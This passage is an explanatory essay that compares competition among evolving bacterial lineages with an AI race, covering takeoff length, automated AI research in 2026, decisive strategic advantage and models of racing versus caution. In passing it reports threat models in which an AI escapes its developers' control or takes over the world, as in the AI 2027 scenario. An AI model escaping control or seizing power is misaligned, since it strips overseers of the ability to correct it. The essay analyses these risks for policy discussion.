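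The winners probably needed some luck too. If the gap closed at a steady rate, they would have caught up after about 660 generations, and by then they would have been nearly extinct. A company in the same position would need enough money to survive until its better design paid off.

Woods and colleagues measured fitness in competitions that lasted about a day. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* points out that such competitions do not directly measure how well a strain does over hundreds of generations. AI leaderboards have the same limitation, since they rank models by what they can do now, not by how much their developers can still improve them.

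Competition between lineages also slows improvement. In a large population, several lineages may have useful mutations at the same time, but the bacteria in Lenski's experiment cannot exchange genes to combine them. When one lineage takes over, the others die out and their useful mutations are lost. Biologists call this clonal interference. Because of it, doubling the number of useful mutations does not double the speed of improvement.

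### Mutators

Mutator strains have defects in the systems that prevent or repair copying errors, and some mutate over a hundred times as often as normal strains. They are the closest biological match to a developer that iterates faster than its rivals, although they produce more mutations per generation rather than reproducing faster.

In 1983 Lin Chao and Edward Cox grew a mutator strain of *E. coli* together with a normal one. The mutator usually won, but it lost if it started as fewer than roughly one in ten thousand cells. The next useful mutation is more likely to appear in whichever strain produces more mutations in total. If a mutator mutates 100 times as often but its rival has 1,000 times as many cells, the rival produces ten times as many mutations. A small company that iterates quickly could lose to a large, slower one for the same reason, if the large company runs more experiments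 overall.

Arjan de Visser, Lenski and colleagues found in 1999 that mutators adapted faster only in small or already well-adapted populations. In large, poorly adapted populations, useful mutations were already common, so clonal interference canceled most of the benefit of more mutations.

Mutators also produce more harmful mutations. If a normal strain has one harmful mutation in every 2,000 copies, a mutator with 100 times the mutation rate has one in every 20, so about 5% of its offspring are worse than their parent. These harmful mutations continue after the useful ones have run out. In 2001 Antoine Giraud and colleagues reported that mutators did better than normal bacteria at first in the guts of mice, but lost this advantage once the bacteria had adapted. The mutators had also picked up mutations that often harmed them in other environments.

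Mutators took over in six of Lenski's twelve populations, and later mutations partly lowered the mutation rate in at least one of these. Bacteria can also evolve a high mutation rate only in the part of their DNA where it is useful. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues that forced *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two states. One lineage evolved a short, very easily mutated stretch of DNA that let it switch quickly.

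Developers can avoid much of the harm from bad changes by testing them first, as the Stockfish developers do, whereas a bacterium can't test a mutation without living with it. Faster iteration should therefore harm a careful developer less than it harms a mutator, but a company that releases more often by testing less would lose some of this advantage.

### Newts and virus variants

Pacific newts contain a powerful nerve poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. The life–dinner principle would normally favor the newts, but a poisonous newt can kill a snake, so the stakes are more equal. In 2008 Charles Hanifin and two colleagues compared newts and snakes from the same places across western North America. In more than a third of these places, the snakes were so resistant that the local newts' poison no longer affected the arms race, but the newts were not that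 far ahead anywhere.

A few mutations with large effects gave the snakes most of this resistance. A slightly more poisonous newt is then no safer from them, so natural selection does little to favor it. One large improvement can end, at least for a time, a race that small improvements had kept close. Brockhurst and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may mean the race is winding down, which could eventually bring the two sides closer again.

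Variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, replaced one another much faster. In the United States, Alpha became the most common variant around April 2021, Delta by early July and Omicron in late December. Neither Delta nor Omicron descended from the variant it replaced. Omicron had more than 30 mutations in the protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Many researchers think these accumulated unnoticed during one person's long infection.

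From 2022 to 2025, new COVID variants kept replacing old ones, but every dominant variant descended from Omicron. The new leader often came from the same family as the old one, as with OpenAI's successive leading models. But a variant weakens its own position as it spreads, because the people it infects gain some immunity to it and its close relatives. A product usually becomes easier to sell as it grows more popular, so market leaders would probably change less often than dominant variants did.

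### Differences between lineages and companies

The findings that depend on the number and value of attempts should carry over best to companies, because they don't rely on anything specific to DNA. A slower developer with more resources can make more attempts than a faster one, and a follower can overtake the leader if each of its improvements is worth more.

Unlike evolving bacteria, companies can plan. A company can deliberately release a weaker product if its design has more potential, whereas the eventual winners in Lenski's population did not choose to be less fit early on. A company can also buy a rival, as Seagate did with Conner, or adopt a new method before it falls behind.

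The other large difference is that companies can copy each other, while a lineage in Lenski's experiment has to find every improvement itself. That corresponds to a copying rate of zero in the gap equation, so the experiment probably exaggerates how far a company could pull ahead by improving faster. Copying does happen elsewhere in nature. Bacteria exchange genes, and viruses can combine. XBB, a variant that spread widely in early 2023, combined parts of two Omicron lineages.

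A strain that falls far enough behind in a flask also disappears for good, whereas a company can regain its lead, as Samsung did in DRAM within a year of losing first place.

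## Forecasts of an AI race in which AI does the research

An AI lab can use its best model to write code, run experiments and analyze results for the next model, whereas a faster disk drive does little to help its maker design the next drive. A lab that is ahead may therefore also improve faster. Some forecasters expect this to turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance. Others expect several developers to speed up in the same way at almost the same time.

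### Takeoff length and typical leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for a single winner in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether the first project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one could be over within minutes, hours or days.

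Bostrom compared these takeoff lengths with the usual gaps between rivals in past technology races, which ran from a few months to a few years. Suppose the second project is six months behind. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes more than five months before the follower begins. If it lasts 18 months, the leader is a third of the way through when the follower begins, and if it lasts 20 years, the leader is only 2.5% of the way through. The Global Priorities Project points out that a slow takeoff also gives developers time to license copies of their AI and competitors time to build alternatives.

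The draft essay *The polarity problem* makes a similar comparison for AI systems that seek power. If the first such system gains power quickly compared with the time until the second appears, it can probably stop the second from becoming a threat.

Bostrom also described a crossover point, after which an AI's further improvement comes mostly from its own work. Discussing the book in *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) noted that before crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. A leader would then have little chance to pull away until crossover.

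### What a three-month lead is worth

A three-month lag is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's earlier estimate that this length doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate of the doubling time as 3.6 months.

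| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to a follower three months behind | Lag at which the leader is eight times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 36 months |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 21 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 11 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 3 months |

Automated research could shorten the doubling time further. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a software feedback loop in which AI systems find better algorithms and those algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then find the next improvement. The loop needs no new chips, so one lab could run it privately in its existing data centers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect such a loop to speed up progress at least somewhat, but warn that shortages of computing power could dampen the effect.

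The loop speeds up or fades depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software quality doubles the amount of research it can do. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 25% less time. If it requires 2.5 times as much work, it takes 25% more time.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 25% less time than the one before. A follower with equal resources goes through the same doublings three months after the leader.

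| Months since the leader started | Calendar lag | Leader's capability relative to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 1.2 times |
| 24 | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 36 | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 42 | 3 months | 2.7 times |
| 45 | 3 months | 5.3 times |

(The formula gives infinite capability at 48 months, so real progress would have to hit some limit before then.)

The capability gap widens but the lag stays at three months, as with the two cars on Kokotajlo's motorway ramp. To lengthen the lag, the leader needs something the follower will still lack three months later, such as more computing power.

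People who expect one winner often overlook this distinction. Amadori and colleagues describe them as believing that once AI does AI research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. They quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. The leading labs were still overtaking one another in public rankings in late 2026, although they could later pull away from everyone else as a group.

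### Dominance after a gradual takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that an AI takeoff lasting years could still end with one winner. Kokotajlo saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world, even if AI only repeated the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

He started by imagining an Elo rating for countries at war. A difference of 400 points gives the stronger side about a 90% chance of winning, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He thought one state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier at several times in the past 300 years. No state had such a lead over its contemporaries, because knowledge spread too easily.

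Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets better than a whole economy could. In his model, every project uses all published discoveries plus its own private ones. To stay ahead, the leader therefore needs only the largest private collection, not more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. He expected leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and live on money from investors or governments. He also doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research.

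In his example, the leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they would equal only 5 to 50. The lead would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least sixty times as fast. He later made a correction that weakens the argument further, which is that leads in clock time shrink when everyone speeds up. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain enough of an advantage.

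In 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company uses each new model to speed up work on the next. China steals one of the models but remains behind. In one ending the company keeps racing and humans lose control of the AI, and in the other it uses a three-month lead to make its AI safe.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that two economies growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. But if AI can do all work, a larger economy can build more AI systems and robots, which then produce still more, so its growth rate may rise with its size.

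In Forethought's equation, an economy of initial size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose one economy starts with 60% of world output and annual growth of 6%, and the other starts with 40% and annual growth of 4%. The larger economy's share of output rises to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16.5.

Trade makes this much harder. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so if the other countries traded among themselves, the United States could not outgrow them all with its current share of about a quarter of world output. It would need more than half. Forethought considers a share that large plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

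Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. In Forethought's example, output falls to a third of its previous level, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection. An American lab might have the best AI, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are in other countries. The lab would earn the most by selling its AI abroad, for instance to help German workers build robots in German factories, but Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

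A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects secrets to become easier to keep once AI replaces the researchers, because there would be no human employees to leak them or spy for a rival. On this view, even a small country could win if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. That outcome depends on software continuing to improve until the leader has used it to build factories and robots. If software reached a limit first, other countries could obtain equally good AI before most of the factories were built.

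### Capability and power

A developer whose AI is 1.8 times as capable does not necessarily have 1.8 times as much power. On METR's newer tasks, the best public models succeed about half the time at work that takes people up to 27 hours. For a follower three months behind, the limit would be about 15 hours. In many jobs, the follower could make up the difference by dividing the work into shorter pieces. The gap would matter far more if some valuable task, such as breaking into a rival's military network, took 20 hours and could not be divided.

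Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no single step in capability may be decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) For example, a level-30 AI might let its owner dominate a rival with a level-15 AI but give little advantage over a rival with a level-29 AI. They also cite research on earlier technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Thousands of drones would still have to be built, even if better software can design them quickly.

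A rival's nuclear weapons would be especially hard for an AI leader to neutralize. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defense. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this.

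The atomic bomb is a useful test, because the United States alone had it for four years and did not take over the world. Readers in KatjaGrace's discussion disagreed about whether it could have. One thought an early attack on Soviet cities would have succeeded. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a $1 billion budget. If it became 1,000 times as productive, its output would still be smaller than the world's military spending, and a 10,000-fold gain, to $10 trillion, would give it only a modest share of the world economy. This argument has weakened as AI budgets have grown. A company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion.

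### Reasons to expect several winners

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2008 debate that powerful AI would come from many small innovations across many organizations, which would make it hard for one team to get far ahead. Christiano took a similar view, seeing little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities jumped very fast. He agreed with Bostrom that such a jump could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. He also thought a government would be more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant company than to let it become a military threat.

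Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries cannot gain a lasting lead by removing safety rules. The top American model's lead over the best Chinese one on the Arena leaderboard fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri attributes this partly to a 280-fold fall, over about two years, in the price of running a model of a given quality.

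These figures make the rivals look closer than they are, because old tests barely distinguish the best models and matching an old model is easier than matching the newest one. The best Chinese models were still about four to six months behind on Epoch AI's index in 2026.

A follower can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of security, while stopping a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state requires the fifth. The thief would immediately match the model it stole. But if it then made no progress of its own and the leader kept doubling its capability every 3.6 months, the leader would be twice as capable as the thief after one doubling. To keep up, a thief needs the staff and computing power to improve what it steals, or has to steal repeatedly.

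A country that fears permanent defeat might also sabotage its rival's data centers or attack them with missiles. Better theft and sabotage could keep the race close, but a war over data centers would not be a stable balance of power.

Finally, a decisive advantage requires the leader to control its own AI. A very rapid takeoff makes this harder because developers have less time to notice and correct problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the AI escapes control, the company or country that built it hasn't won anything. The race could then end with a dominant power that wasn't one of the original competitors.

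### Automated research in 2026

AI has already sped up AI research considerably. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually deep access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI.) METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

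Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which applies when AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations are very uncertain because the range in METR's estimate is wide.

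OpenAI also reports a speed-up. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Humans still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than the amount of code its staff write or the number of experiments they run.

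*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports uneven results in OpenAI's November update. Agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Tasks that AI can't do limit the overall speed-up. Even if AI instantly completed 46% of all research work, the remaining 54% would keep the speed-up below 1.9 times.

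Models do worst on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model efficiently on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is good.

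This evidence supports fast progress more strongly than it supports a single winner. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its result does not show whether companies further behind gained less. If OpenAI and Anthropic are both accelerating, neither necessarily gains on the other. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies measure how they divide their computing power, how much of their budget goes to computing instead of staff, and how their researchers spend their time. Comparable figures from several labs would make it much easier to see which lab benefits most.

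### Who gains most from automation

At the current pace, older AI tools would put a follower at only a small disadvantage. Suppose the leader's research speed rose steadily from normal to twice normal over the past year, and a follower uses tools that are three months older. The leader now makes two months of normal progress every month and the follower makes 1.75, so the gap between them grows by a quarter of a month's normal progress each month.

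The gap is about 5.6 months of normal progress. If the follower also closes a tenth of it each month by copying, about the rate in Gan's scenario, it recovers 0.56 months of progress per month. Copying would then more than offset the benefit of the leader's better tools. The gap could instead grow if research became ten times as fast while copying stayed the same.

Followers can often buy the leader's tools too, in which case the leader's extra speed comes mostly from models it has not yet released. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a private model about 114 days ahead of release, as Anthropic's Mythos was, would be about twice as capable as the best one on sale. But delaying a release also delays the revenue a lab needs to pay for computing.

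Kokotajlo's prediction that the leaders would go quiet has only partly come true. Labs still sell their best models fairly soon after finishing them, but they have become more secretive about how they make them. When Anthropic published its assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Computing power could give a leader a more lasting advantage, since it determines how many AI researchers a lab can run and how many experiments they can do. Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so with equally good models it could run about ten times as many AI researchers. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, the United States would do research about 3.2 times as fast as China. Without copying, its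 lead would grow by eight months every year.

China's strength in educating AI researchers would also matter less if AI did most of the research. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had earned their first degree there. With research automated, export controls on chips would restrict Chinese research much more directly than they do now. It is less clear that hardware would entrench any one of the leading American labs, since they can all afford enormous data centers.

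### How a lead affects caution

A developer that is far ahead can be careful and still win. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in 2013. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow it down, and the developer with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance of avoiding disaster.

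Suppose taking full precautions lowers a developer's capability by one unit, and that winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the rival wins safely, a developer gets 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the two are. If each knows the other's capability, a leader that is Δ units ahead can take a share Δ/e of full precautions. If it took more, the follower would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake. The chance of disaster equals the share of precautions the leader skips, which is 1 − Δ/e.

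| Leader's advantage | Disaster if losing to a rival is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Disaster if losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

In this model, halving the hostility between rivals reduces the risk of disaster as much as doubling the lead. The model's probabilities depend on the assumption that a developer who takes no precautions always causes a disaster, so they are not forecasts.

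*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can pause or race. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe, both race. If the leader is well ahead and fears catastrophe, it may pause, but a follower that fears catastrophe less may use the pause to catch up. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause.

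The follower's choice depends heavily on what the loser gets. At the paper's 15% risk of catastrophe, if the leader has paused and the loser gets nothing, the follower would race unless it thought catastrophe was at least 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. If the loser gets 30% of the value of winning, the threshold falls to 3.7 times. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause more stable, provided the follower believed it.

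Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if the pace of progress doubles, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The free world must prevail* (2024) that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation, so he wanted the United States to build a large lead.

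The leader has to use its lead for safety, though, and with a three-month lead it can pause for only about three months before a follower moving at the same pace catches up. A wide lead also makes the rival more afraid of permanent defeat, which raises the risk of sabotage or war. The safest gap may be one that gives the leader time to be careful without convincing the follower that it is about to lose permanently.

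### Proposals to slow the race

Several proposals would slow all the developers together, so that none has to give up its position. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Lawfare, the plan relies on the United States and China being very open with each other about their AI research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

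OpenAI does not treat rapid self-improvement as a goal it must pursue. In its September report, it made further progress conditional on keeping humans in control and on informed democratic choices. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so American efforts to win could create the competition they are meant to prevent.

Openness can do harm if it reveals too much. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that developers may take more risks when they know exactly how close their rivals are, and detailed information about methods would help followers copy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some figures confidentially and perhaps combine them across the industry. Figures on how labs use their computing power could help governments check whether AI research was speeding up without revealing each lab's discoveries to the others.
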